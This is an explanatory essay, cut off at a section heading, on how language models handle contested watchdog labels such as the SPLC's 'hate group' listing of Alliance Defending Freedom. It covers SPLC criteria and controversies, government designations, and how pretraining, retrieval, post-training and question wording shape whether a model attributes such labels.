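# How language models handle "hate group" and "extremist" labels that watchdog groups give to organizations

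## Who labels organizations, by what criteria, and why the labels are disputed

Watchdogs are private groups, many of them American, that monitor other organizations and publish judgments about them. A watchdog label is a category, such as "hate group" or "extremist", that a watchdog assigns to an organization using the watchdog's own criteria. Organizations often reject these labels. A contested label is one that the labeled organization or informed observers dispute.

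Journalists, companies and officials have repeated watchdog labels for decades. People now also ask about organizations using chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are built on large language models. A model's answer may state the label as fact, attribute it to the watchdog by name, leave it out, or offer a separate assessment of the organization. Choosing well among these options takes some knowledge of how watchdogs arrive at their labels and what the labels mean.

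### Alliance Defending Freedom

Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) is a Christian legal organization based in Scottsdale, Arizona. About thirty leaders of the Christian right launched it in 1994. It funds and brings lawsuits over religious liberty, abortion and sexuality, and trains lawyers and law students. It has held special consultative status at the United Nations since 2010. ADF won *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018) and *303 Creative* (2023) at the US Supreme Court, both for business owners who objected to making cakes or websites for same-sex weddings.

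The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights nonprofit in Montgomery, Alabama, has listed Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) as an anti-LGBTQ hate group since 2016. The SPLC became known for winning court judgments that put Klan and neo-Nazi organizations out of business. Those victories drew hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, according to OPB's *The SPLC survived firebombs and death threats. Will it survive Trump 2.0?* (2026).

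In *Why is Alliance Defending Freedom a Hate Group?* (2020), the SPLC justifies the listing by saying that ADF has supported making it a crime to be LGBTQ+ in the United States and abroad, backed laws requiring the sterilization of transgender Europeans, and linked being LGBTQ+ to pedophilia. The evidence is in a longer SPLC profile, *Alliance Defending Freedom*, which opens with thirteen dated quotations. In a 2003 brief to the Supreme Court in *Lawrence v. Texas*, the case that ended criminal bans on gay sex, an ADF attorney wrote that "same-sex sodomy is a distinct public health problem". In a book published the same year, Alan Sears, ADF's president until 2017, and Craig Osten wrote of homosexual behavior and pedophilia that "the two are often intrinsically linked". In 2013, the former head of ADF's international arm praised an Indian court for restoring India's ban on gay sex.

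Eleven of the thirteen quotations are older than the 2016 listing. The other two, both from 2019, concern transgender women. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reviewed the SPLC's evidence when Mike Johnson, a former ADF lawyer, was Speaker of the House. Its article *Did Mike Johnson work for a hate group?* describes examples spread over 23 years, many of them more than a decade old.

Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) rejects the "hate group" label that the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) gives it. In ADF's *ADF, other conservative groups call on Trump admin to sever ties* (2025), its president, Kristen Waggoner, called the SPLC's list "bogus" and accused the SPLC of using the word "hate" to silence opponents. Ryan Bangert, a senior vice president, told the House Judiciary Committee in June 2026 that ADF is "mainstream". An opinion piece in The New Republic that defends the label responds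 that Bangert did not dispute the conduct behind it. Some people who are not ADF's usual allies also defend it, including Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union.

Both sides could accept every quotation in the profile and still disagree. Readers who hold an organization responsible for what its leaders published until it retracts it will find the record damning, and Sears's book was still on sale when the SPLC wrote the profile. The record contains much less for readers who want to know what ADF argues now. The SPLC also infers a belief from a legal position. ADF told the Supreme Court that Texas could constitutionally punish gay sex, and the SPLC concludes that ADF "believes that is OK to put LGBTQ+ people in prison". The inference is fair, since ADF chose to file a brief in someone else's case, but ADF's brief didn't state that belief directly. The term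 "hate group" is another source of disagreement, because it makes most people think of the Klan, while the SPLC's definition requires much less than that.

### How the SPLC makes the Hate Map

The SPLC has published a yearly census of groups since 1990 and plots it on what it calls the Hate Map. Its *Frequently asked questions about hate and antigovernment groups* (2017, since revised) defines a hate group as an organization or collection of individuals with "beliefs or practices that attack or malign an entire class of people", typically because of "immutable characteristics". The SPLC may find those beliefs in a group's official statements or principles, its leaders' statements, or its activities.

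Any one of these is enough, so a group can be listed for its leader's remarks even if its official program doesn't support the listing. A group doesn't need to have committed crimes or violence. The SPLC defends this choice with the example of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white nationalist group whose members have no record of violence. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers in Charleston in 2015, belonged to no hate group but took inspiration from the council's ideas. The SPLC reasons that if ideas can lead to killing in this way, a monitor should look at ideology. By the same reasoning, it leaves racist prison gangs off the list because their aims are mainly criminal. It also excludes individuals and foreign groups.

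The SPLC compares its criteria to the FBI's definition of a hate crime. The comparison holds only for the characteristics that both cover, such as race, religion and sexual orientation, because the FBI is defining a motive for a crime and the SPLC doesn't require a crime. The word "malign" in the SPLC's criteria also calls for judgment. The SPLC doesn't specify how many statements are enough, when a statement is too old to count, or how much weight to give a retraction. Much of the argument over ADF is about these questions.

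The same map also lists "antigovernment" groups. The SPLC defines an antigovernment group as one that believes the federal government is tyrannical and "traffics in conspiracy theories" about leftist elites who seek a "New World Order". The definition does not require hatred of a class of people, although the SPLC holds that antigovernment groups and hate groups often overlap. The SPLC lists Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' organization that campaigns over school lessons and library books, as an antigovernment group, so it is inaccurate to write that the SPLC calls it a hate group.

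In 2025, more than half of the entries on the SPLC's Hate Map were not hate groups by the SPLC's own classification, though the map's name makes it easy to mistake them for hate groups. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* breaks the total of 1,263 down into 556 hate groups and 707 antigovernment groups.

The SPLC's staff decide which groups to label. Analysts and researchers in its Intelligence Project department spend a year reading groups' publications, news reports, and tips from the public, law enforcement and "field sources". The department can also change the categories. In *Equity Through Accuracy* (2020), the SPLC announced that it was eliminating the "Black Separatist" category and moving those groups to others, such as antisemitism. It said the groups were on its map for their antisemitic, anti-LGBTQ and male supremacist views, and never for opposing white supremacy. The SPLC continued to monitor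 the groups, and said it had made the change after many internal and external conversations.

The SPLC's account of its method describes no appeal process. A group has no stated right to see the evidence before publication, respond to it, or put its case to anyone outside the department. The SPLC does repeat the whole process every year, so it can regularly drop groups that have become inactive. A threat of legal action has also worked at least once. In 2018 the SPLC apologized and paid about $3.4 million to Maajid Nawaz, a British Muslim campaigner against Islamism, and his organization, after including Nawaz in a guide to anti-Muslim extremists. But legal action is expensive, and few organizations could count on it.

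The SPLC openly states that it counts each chapter of a larger organization separately, "because the number indicates reach and organizing activity". Critics count 251 chapters of Moms for Liberty among the 1,371 entries on the 2024 map, which would make one organization responsible for about 18 percent of them. Tyler O'Neil, a reporter at the conservative Daily Signal and the author of a book against the SPLC, argued in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee that the SPLC exaggerates hate and makes Klan-style animus look more mainstream than it is. He put the inflation from chapter counting at 267 percent. Whatever the exact figure, the total measures local activity, not the number of separate organizations.

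O'Neil also quoted Bob Moser, a former SPLC writer, who recalled that hate "always continued to be on the rise" in the center's reports. But the 2024 total was 5 percent lower than the year before, and the 2025 total fell by about another 8 percent. Tang, in *Hate groups in the US decline but their influence grows, report shows*, relayed the SPLC's explanation that people feel less need to organize now that their beliefs have become normal in government and public debate. The SPLC gave a similar explanation in its next report, describing a hard right that had moved "from extreme to establishment", a phrase quoted in Axios' *SPLC report* (2026). This may well be true, but the SPLC calls its count a barometer, and the count is a poor one if a rise means more hate and a fall means that hate has gone mainstream.

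### Other watchdogs

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which American Jews founded in 1913 to fight antisemitism, is the other large labeller in the United States. Its Center on Extremism tracks incidents, keeps a database of hate symbols and writes background pages on movements and groups. Until the autumn of 2025, the ADL also published a Glossary of Extremism and Hate with more than a thousand entries. After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk that September, conservatives attacked the glossary's entry on his youth organization, Turning Point USA. The ADL then withdrew the whole glossary, saying many entries were out of date. Copies and quotations of the entries are still widespread online. Critics on the left also object when the ADL uses the language of extremism to describe pro-Palestinian groups such as Students for Justice in Palestine.

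Other watchdogs focus mainly on left-leaning organizations. InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, profiles foundations, unions, advocacy groups and rival watchdogs. It places them on a political spectrum, using terms such as "left-of-center", and keeps no list of hate groups. According to InfluenceWatch's *Southern Poverty Law Center*, the SPLC "uses its former credibility to smear its political foes" and lumps mainstream conservatives and anti-extremist Muslims together with neo-Nazis. A model that uses this page to answer a question about the SPLC faces the same choice as one that uses the SPLC's page to answer a question about Alliance Defending Freedom.

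The website Canary Mission publishes dossiers on students, academics and organizations, most of them pro-Palestinian, and accuses them of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Its operators are anonymous, so readers cannot judge their expertise or interests. Even so, a senior Homeland Security official testified in federal court in July 2025 that investigators had taken names of student protesters from the site.

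These watchdogs use similar terms, but they have different aims and apply different criteria to different kinds of evidence. An "extremist" label from the ADL, a place on the SPLC's map and a Canary Mission dossier are therefore not equivalent. When two watchdogs agree about an organization, they may have reached that view separately, or one may have copied the other.

### Government designations

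A government designation is a listing that a public authority makes under a legal power. For example, the US State Department lists foreign terrorist organizations under section 219 of the Immigration and Nationality Act. To add a group, the Secretary of State must find that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or retains the capability and intent to do so, and that it threatens US nationals or national security. The Secretary notifies Congress seven days in advance and publishes the decision in the Federal Register. The group then has thirty days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review.

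Anyone who knowingly gives a listed group material support faces up to twenty years in prison. Banks must hold on to the group's funds, and its foreign members can lose the right to enter the country. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 similarly lets the Home Secretary ban a group, which makes membership a crime. The group can take its case to a special appeals commission.

A government terrorist designation can be mistaken or political and still be in force, but the organization can contest it through a legal procedure. The United States put the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group, on its list of foreign terrorist organizations in 1997, and the group fought the listing in court for years. In 2012 the appeals court ordered the Secretary of State to decide on its petition, and the Secretary removed the group from the list. Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) has no such procedure for contesting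 a watchdog's "hate group" label. A watchdog needs no legal power to publish its opinion, and US courts have mostly treated labels of this kind as protected speech. The label by itself takes away none of ADF's legal rights.

No comparable statute covers domestic organizations in the United States. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order that called antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a "domestic terrorist organization", but Congress has never created a list of such organizations, and the order could not by itself trigger the penalties of section 219. The country therefore has no official register of domestic extremist organizations, which is probably one reason private lists became so influential.

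Government listings and watchdog labels are different kinds of claim. The public record shows whether and when the State Department listed a group, but deciding whether a group "attacks or maligns" a class of people requires judgment, even when the evidence is strong.

### The SPLC's standing since October 2025

The SPLC's reputation had suffered before the government turned against it. In 2019 it dismissed its co-founder, Morris Dees, amid claims of sexual harassment and racial discrimination, and OPB traces reports of internal trouble to the Montgomery Advertiser's coverage in 1995. Federal law enforcement still kept treating the SPLC as a source of information on extremist groups.

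That ended in October 2025, when FBI Director Kash Patel cut the bureau's ties with the SPLC, days after doing the same to the ADL. Patel told The Daily Signal of the decision, according to its article *Biden FBI Cited SPLC in Taking Thousands of Actions*. On 3 October, Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) and eight other organizations wrote to the White House asking the whole administration to disavow the SPLC. ADF thanked the FBI for its "swift action" the same day. The break shows that the bureau's current leadership distrusts the SPLC, but it came without any published review of individual listings.

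On 21 April 2026, a federal grand jury in Montgomery indicted the SPLC on eleven counts. Wang (2026), in *Southern Poverty Law Center Indicted on Federal Fraud Charges*, lists six counts of wire fraud and four of false statements to a bank; the eleventh is conspiracy to commit concealment money laundering. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Charges Southern Poverty Law Center for Wire Fraud*, the SPLC secretly paid more than $3 million between 2014 and 2023 to people associated with the Ku Klux Klan, the National Socialist Party of America and other violent groups. Prosecutors allege that it used bank accounts in the names of fictitious entities, and that donors believed their money was being used to fight those groups.

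A *Superseding Indictment* (2026) replaced the first on 2 June, adding detail but no new charges. Prosecutors now put the payments at $4.1 million. They also alleged that informants had recruited new members and bought materials for cross burnings and Klan robes, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. says it has obtained superseding indictment*.

The SPLC denies all of the allegations and calls them "provably wrong", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paxton opens investigation into SPLC as judge sets trial for fraud case*. Its interim president, Bryan Fair, pleaded not guilty on its behalf on 7 May. The SPLC says that the informants gathered intelligence that helped prevent violence, and that federal authorities had known about parts of the program for years. It credits one informant with stopping a planned attack on a synagogue and an LGBTQ bar in Las Vegas, and another with leading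 police to a neo-Nazi group's bomb laboratory.

The charges concern what the SPLC told its donors and banks about its payments to informants. As CBS News notes, they do not stem from the general practice of paying informants, which the FBI also does. The jury could reach a verdict on every count without deciding whether ADF is a hate group. That label rests on books, briefs and public remarks that anyone can look up, not on secret sources. The groups that prosecutors say received money are, if anything, the ones whose labels nobody contests, and the Justice Department itself calls them "violent extremist groups".

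The case could bear on the SPLC's work in two limited ways. If informants recruited members, the SPLC helped to enlarge some of the movements it was counting. If the SPLC deceived its donors, it would also deserve less trust on matters that outsiders cannot check. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche went much further and accused the SPLC of "manufacturing racism to justify its existence", but the jury could convict without accepting that claim.

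In a motion of 26 May, the SPLC (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that the prosecution was vindictive. The motion opened with President Trump's description of the SPLC as "one of the greatest political scams in American History". The Society for the Rule of Law, a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers, filed a brief in support. On 7 August, Judge Emily Marks refused to dismiss the charges, because the SPLC had not shown the animus that the law requires, according to Law360's *SPLC Bid To Get Charges Tossed As Vindictive Falls Short*.

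Later in August, a second superseding indictment added an individual defendant, Heidi Beirich, who has also pleaded not guilty. The Washington Examiner's *Former SPLC chief financial officer pleads not guilty in donor fraud case* identifies Beirich as a former SPLC chief financial officer and a former director of the Intelligence Project, the department that produces the Hate Map. But the charges against Beirich are for conspiracy over the same payments and bank accounts, and do not concern the choice of groups for the map.

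The SPLC asked to be tried separately from its former CFO, and sooner, arguing that delay was hurting it. Three large charities that manage donors' giving accounts, Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and DAFgiving360, had already stopped letting their clients send it money. According to *Judge Rejects Leftist Group's Motion to Sever Its Case From Former CFO* (O'Neil, 2026), Judge Marks called such consequences "regrettable" but denied the request, and moved the joint trial from 5 October 2026 to 1 February 2027.

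Since then the two sides have fought over evidence. In October the SPLC sought permission to subpoena a former informant, "F-9", who had been voluntarily giving material to the government. In November prosecutors asked Marks to keep from the jury any argument that the SPLC ran the informant program "for good reasons", and any account of the good it did. Klasfeld and Williams (2026), in *Trump DOJ tries to keep SPLC's main defense from jury*, thought such an order would severely weaken the defense. Beirich has renewed the claim of vindictive prosecution with new evidence. In early December 2026 both defendants were still awaiting trial, and the SPLC still listed ADF.

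## How a watchdog's label gets into a model's answer

A watchdog's label can reach a language model's answer by four routes. The model may have learned the label in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The label may also come from retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question and answering from them. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers, can make the label more or less likely to appear. Users can also include the label in their question.

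A fix for one route does little for the others. If a developer stopped a chatbot from fetching the Southern Poverty Law Center's (SPLC) pages, for example, the model would still have learned about the SPLC's list in pretraining.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model estimates how probable each possible next word in a text is. The training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. After a very large number of adjustments, a phrase that often follows an organization's name becomes a likely continuation of it. The procedure doesn't store the watchdog's name in a separate field, so the model attributes the label to the watchdog only if the words of the attribution are also likely.

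A model can drop the attribution from a label because writers word attributions in many different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 sentences in the training text connect an organization with the words "hate group". Thirty state flatly that it is one. The other 70 say who applies the label, using seven phrasings, such as "the SPLC lists it as" or "civil rights monitors have called it", in ten sentences each. The flat statement is then three times as common as any single attribution, even though most of the sentences attribute the label. A model that always chose the most common form would state the label as fact. The effect is probably weaker than this example suggests, because real models produce text a word at a time and can group phrasings with similar meanings, but the label still appears in all 100 sentences.

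A model can drop the attribution and state in its own voice a label that the source attributed to a watchdog. In an invented example, a newspaper writes, "The Harbor Family Council, which the watchdog Civic Monitor lists as a hate group for its statements about gay parents, sued the school district on Tuesday." A summary shortens this to "The Harbor Family Council, a listed hate group, has sued the school district." Someone later asks a chatbot what the council is, and it answers, "The Harbor Family Council is a hate group that has sued a school district."

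The first cut removed the watchdog's name and its reasons. The second removed "listed", the last sign that the label was someone's judgment. Editors routinely make cuts like these to save space, and a reader who checks the answer against the summary will find little wrong with it. Attribution is easier to lose when journalists compress it into an adjective, as in "SPLC-designated hate group", because deleting that one word turns an attributed label into a plain assertion. The same loss can happen within a single answer, when a model summarizes a page it has just fetched. The example illustrates how the error arises but isn't evidence of how common it is.

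Frequency can't fully explain what a model learns, however. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) examines which news outlets models favor when asked about journalistic standards. The researchers searched ten widely used collections of training text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not predict the models' rankings. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. How often "Alliance Defending Freedom" and "hate group" occur together would probably be just as poor a guide to what a model says about Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), because many of the texts that contain both, including ADF's own, dispute the label.

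### Which websites let AI crawlers in

What a model learns also depends on whose text its developer could collect. AI companies gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. A website's owner can ask that particular crawlers not copy its pages by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the major AI crawlers generally follow these requests.

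Reliable news sites now make such requests far more often than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared about 3,400 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23 percent in September 2023. Reputable sites also tend to be more popular, and popular sites have more money and staff to manage crawlers, so reliability may not be the cause.

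The blocking also varies with an outlet's politics. *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), a press release from PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, summarizes a study of 153 US news and political outlets. The median center-left outlet blocked all seven of the most important AI crawlers, while the median conservative outlet blocked none. The sponsors conclude that the open web available for training is tilting toward conservative and less accurate material.

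A much larger study, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), suggests a somewhat different pattern. Among the million most-visited websites, sites on both the far left and the far right restricted AI crawlers less than moderate sites did. The paper also reports that moderate sources are becoming less common in training datasets relative to hyperpartisan ones.

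None of these three studies looked at watchdog labels. Mainstream newspapers are probably where readers most often find a label with its source attached and a reply from the organization. If those newspapers block AI companies from collecting their articles, the remaining text may contain more flat assertions from one side and more flat denials from the other. The effect is smaller because AI companies still have the text they collected before the blocking began, and publishers have licensed some of their articles to them. According to the PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good release, about a dozen major licensing agreements cover more than 50 publications.

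### Retrieval

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The system turns the question into a search, fetches some pages and gives passages from them to the model, which writes an answer. Both the choice of pages and the weight the model gives each one can raise or lower a watchdog's influence on the answer.

The choice of pages can favor a watchdog's profile of an organization because the profile names the organization repeatedly. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested retrieval models, which score passages by how well they match a question. Scores rose with the number of times a passage mentioned the person or organization in the question, and fell as the passage got longer. The organization's own "About us" page also repeats its name, so it has the same advantage. A long newspaper feature that mentions the organization twice will score lower, even if it is the fairest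 of the three. Commercial search engines use other signals as well, so the advantage in practice may be small.

Which pages a search returns matters most when few pages cover the topic. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small audit conducted in April 2025, tested four chatbots on 13 questions based on Russian disinformation. Of the 416 answers, 34 cited websites in the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. Almost all of those citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reputable outlets had barely covered. The same mechanism would apply to a watchdog's profile, though such a profile isn't disinformation. A search about ADF can turn up its own account, the SPLC's and plenty of independent reporting, but for a local group with a dozen members, the watchdog's entry may be the only detailed page.

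Once a model has the pages, it may treat some sources as more believable than others. Yang and Menczer measured this in an early audit, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023). For the final version, from 2025, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.50 with human experts' scores. Seven of the nine also scored left-leaning sites more generously than right-leaning ones, relative to the experts.

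In one of the cruder mistakes, five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A mistake like this could attach a "hate group" label to the wrong organization, since advocacy groups often have similar names and initials.

A smaller, later test gave a better result. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, found that three models tracked expert ratings closely across 47 American and German outlets. When they compared the models' ratings with opinion surveys, the ratings of American outlets were closest to the views of people on the center-left.

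These ratings matter because the name of a source also affects what models choose when doing other work. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to favor any outlet made little difference, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

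Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found an even stronger effect in models that read images. They showed a model pictures of news articles that differed only in the newspaper's name at the top, and asked whether the source was credible. The model's odds of "yes" over "no" were more than 500 to 1 for The New York Times and almost 100 to 1 against for the National Enquirer. The name of the outlet could override signs that an article was badly sourced, but the name of an author or an authority cited in the text could not. If that result carries over to watchdog labels, the newspaper that prints a sentence such as "the SPLC calls it a hate group" may influence a model more than the SPLC's name does.

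All of these experiments concern news outlets, so they apply to watchdogs only by analogy. None included the strongest models of late 2026, but the preferences grew with model size in both the Khan and the Liao studies, which is a reason to doubt that the newest models lack them.

When a model agrees with the expert ratings in these studies, it may partly be repeating them. Several of the studies take some or all of those ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a private website that grades news outlets and so resembles a watchdog itself. One model that Wenzel Neves and colleagues tested sometimes cited the website by name when explaining its own ratings.

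### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose a search returns five pages that call an organization a hate group: the SPLC's profile, a newspaper article, an encyclopedia entry, a union's blog and a local television station's website. If the last four all took the label from the SPLC, the five pages contain one judgment. If one careful listing should triple the odds that the label fits, five independent listings would multiply the odds by 243 (3^5), but one listing and four copies should still only triple them.

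Models don't reliably make this correction. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations, and attributed each fact to an invented source. The models generally favored governments first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. But when the researchers showed a social media account's version twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, even though the repetition added no new evidence or witness.

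A variation on the test helps to explain why. When two different accounts agreed and the researchers printed their shared version twice, the models again favored it over the government's. When the researchers printed it once, with both accounts named above it, the models still favored the government's version. Repeating the text influenced the models far more than the number of people behind it. Asking the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training on one small model worked better, cutting the effect by up to 79 percent.

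These were artificial tests in which the models had to pick an answer without reasoning first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) reached a similar result using real web pages on 1,635 controversial questions. Naphade gave four models documents that opposed their initial answer. Several different documents changed the answer in 63 to 68 percent of cases, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70 to 77 percent. When different documents did change the answer, fewer were needed. Even so, a label that twenty websites have each reworded is especially likely to mislead a model.

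Repetition can also help the labeled organization. If ADF calls the SPLC's list "bogus" in a press release and a dozen friendly websites rewrite the release, a search may return what looks like a broad consensus against the SPLC.

Larger models in Naphade's study changed their answers less in response to documents. This protects them somewhat from being swayed by many copies of the same claim, but they could also keep a label learned in pretraining even when several fetched pages give good reasons to doubt it.

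Asking the model which documents it relied on doesn't help much. Naphade asked one of the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B, to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26 percent of questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would have been right about 11 percent of the time.

That result weakens a popular way of investigating chatbots, which is to ask them for their sources. A week after Charlie Kirk's murder in September 2025, MRC Free Speech America, a conservative watchdog, asked four chatbots who he was and then what sources they had used. Meta AI named only Wikipedia, which has its own rules on contested labels, and ChatGPT named it first. Both may well have used it, but a chatbot's account of its sources is weaker evidence than a record of the pages the system fetched, and even that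 record doesn't show which page the answer came from.

### Post-training

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Post-training then uses examples, ratings or written principles to teach it to answer questions in a particular manner. In one common method, people or another model compare two answers and mark the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely.

Training on raters' judgments can change how a model uses labels even if nobody involved is thinking about watchdogs. A rater told to reward short, direct answers may choose "It is a hate group" over a longer sentence that names the SPLC and gives the organization's reply, while a rater told to penalize insulting language may choose an answer that leaves the label out. Raters' own politics could matter too. The PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good release lists the demographics of paid raters as a possible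 source of bias, but gives no measurement of the effect.

There is some evidence that post-training changes how models treat sources. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B. One had Meta's usual post-training, and the other was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Their preferences among sources differed markedly. Two chatbots with identical pretraining could therefore handle the same label differently.

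### Anthropic's extremism partners

Developers also bring in outside experts at this stage, and one such arrangement has become controversial. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in a passage on terrorist and violent extremist content on its Transparency Hub that it has worked with three organizations "to validate model performance on extremism". They are the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), American University's Polarization and Extremism Research Lab, and a center at the Middlebury Institute that studies terrorism and extremism.

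Anthropic has also joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, and takes part in its AI working group. According to GIFCT (2026), its main tools include a shared database of digital "fingerprints" that helps technology companies recognize known terrorist and violent extremist content.

In May 2026 the conservative Daily Signal published *Is the Left's Censorship Industrial Complex Pulling the Strings Behind AI?*, an opinion piece attacking these partnerships. O'Neil (2026) argued that the partners would bring the SPLC's view of conservatives into Claude. Two former SPLC employees, Heidi Beirich and Wendy Via, founded GPAHE, which says it "does not cover far-left extremism". The director of the American University lab sits on an SPLC advisory committee, and the lab has published joint reports with the SPLC that repeat the "hate group" label for ADF. The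 Middlebury center has cited the SPLC and criticized Moms for Liberty. O'Neil conceded that GIFCT has no close ties to the SPLC, but said GIFCT had suggested that companies use the Hate Map to identify extremists.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company works with "well-established and nonpartisan" organizations to help prevent people from using AI to incite violence and terrorism. The 23 July 2026 version of the company's page still names all four bodies. The federal charges against Beirich came the following month and are unrelated to Anthropic.

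The ties O'Neil describes are real enough to justify asking what the partners do. But O'Neil infers what Claude says from who the partners are, without quoting any of Claude's answers. Anthropic says the partnerships test how its models handle extremist content. Such a test might check whether Claude will write recruitment material for a violent movement. Explaining to a user what ADF is would be a different task. Neither Anthropic's page nor O'Neil's article contains evidence that the partners decide how Claude describes organizations.

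An indirect influence is still possible. In the child safety section of the same page, Anthropic says that results from outside testing go to the teams that fine-tune its models, who consider using them in training. If tests on extremism work the same way, a partner's idea of who counts as an extremist could affect later versions of Claude. Any effect would depend on the test questions, which the page does not include. Publishing a sample of them would do much to settle the dispute.

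GPAHE's narrow scope is the stronger part of O'Neil's case. An organization that doesn't study the far left is poorly placed to notice if Claude handles far-left violence badly. That is a reason to use other testers too, and Anthropic does, though it doesn't say on its page what each one covers.

### The question itself

The question "What is Alliance Defending Freedom?" calls for a description, in which the SPLC's label is one fact among many. "Is Alliance Defending Freedom a hate group?" calls for a verdict. "Why is Alliance Defending Freedom a hate group?" presupposes that it is one, and a model that simply does as asked will supply reasons.

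The wording also affects what a search finds. The third question is the exact title of the SPLC's 2020 page defending its decision, so that page is likely to be among the best matches. A user who asks why the SPLC smears Christian groups will probably get pages by the SPLC's critics instead. Both users may conclude that the evidence supports what they already thought.

*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) follows a claim through this process in an automated fact-checking system, which first writes imaginary documents about the claim and then searches for real evidence that resembles them. The claim concerned a hospice fraud and the politician Matt Gaetz. When the imaginary documents took a negative or neutral view of the claim, the system correctly judged it false. When they took a positive view, the system found the evidence to be conflicting or cherry-picked. The top search results were much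 the same in each case, but results further down the list differed more. The researchers picked this claim because the verdicts differed, so it shows that framing can change a verdict but is little evidence of how often that happens.

Naphade ran into a related problem when collecting web pages for the test of repeated documents. Finding both sides of a controversial question required searching for it twice, once as a positive statement and once as a negative one. Even then, Naphade had to drop 313 of the 1,948 questions because the searches had not produced usable pages on both sides. A chatbot that searches only for the user's wording is less likely to find the other side.

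Loaded questions can also skew tests of chatbots. In its Charlie Kirk test, MRC Free Speech America asked chatbots whether Wikipedia could be unbiased "given that" its list of reliable sources routinely excludes right-of-center ones. Grok and ChatGPT agreed that the list showed bias, while Gemini called the matter a "complex question". The group did not also ask a neutral version of the question, so readers cannot tell how much of the agreement came from the wording.

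A question can also get the label wrong. Someone might ask why the SPLC calls Moms for Liberty a hate group, though the SPLC does not call it one. An accurate answer has to begin by correcting that mistake, because a model that goes straight to the reasons will have to invent them or take them from the SPLC's criticism of other organizations.

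## The case for repeating the label as an expert finding

The case for repeating a watchdog's label without attribution is that the watchdog is an expert, and models report many expert findings that way. If someone asks whether asbestos causes cancer, a model should say yes, because "one health agency believes so" would make the finding sound less certain than it is. By the same reasoning, a model asked what Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) is could answer that it is an anti-LGBTQ hate group, without mentioning that the label comes from the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC). The SPLC's defenders have made this case mostly about newspapers and law enforcement, but most of it applies to anyone who repeats the label, including a model.

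### Evidence and expertise

The SPLC publishes its criteria, and its profiles include a section called "In Their Own Words" that quotes each group's leaders and publications. Levi argues in *Defending against hate and extremism, SPLC safeguards democracy, civil rights* that groups complain about being on the map but "have not disputed the reasons", meaning the statements and actions that the SPLC cites. Levi is the SPLC's chief strategy officer and so not a neutral source, but the dispute over ADF fits this description because it is about what the quotations show.

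A reader can confirm a quotation without understanding what it means to its intended audience. White nationalists in particular often use coded language. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (University of Waterloo, 2016) points out that people normally solve this kind of problem by deferring to specialists, since few have the time or training to judge for themselves whether, for example, genetically modified food is safe.

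The SPLC's researchers have followed these movements for decades and have had sources that most scholars lack. In an article that Columbia Gorge News carried in 2026, Arie Perliger, who studies extremism at UMass Lowell, describes four ways to learn about violent movements: interviewing members, observing rallies, collecting online posts, and cultivating insiders. Watchdogs and investigative journalists rely on insiders, but academics rarely use them.

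Inside sources are most useful when a group hides its plans, as a Klan chapter does. They add little to the case for labeling Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) a hate group, because that case is based on public documents.

### The civil rights groups' defense

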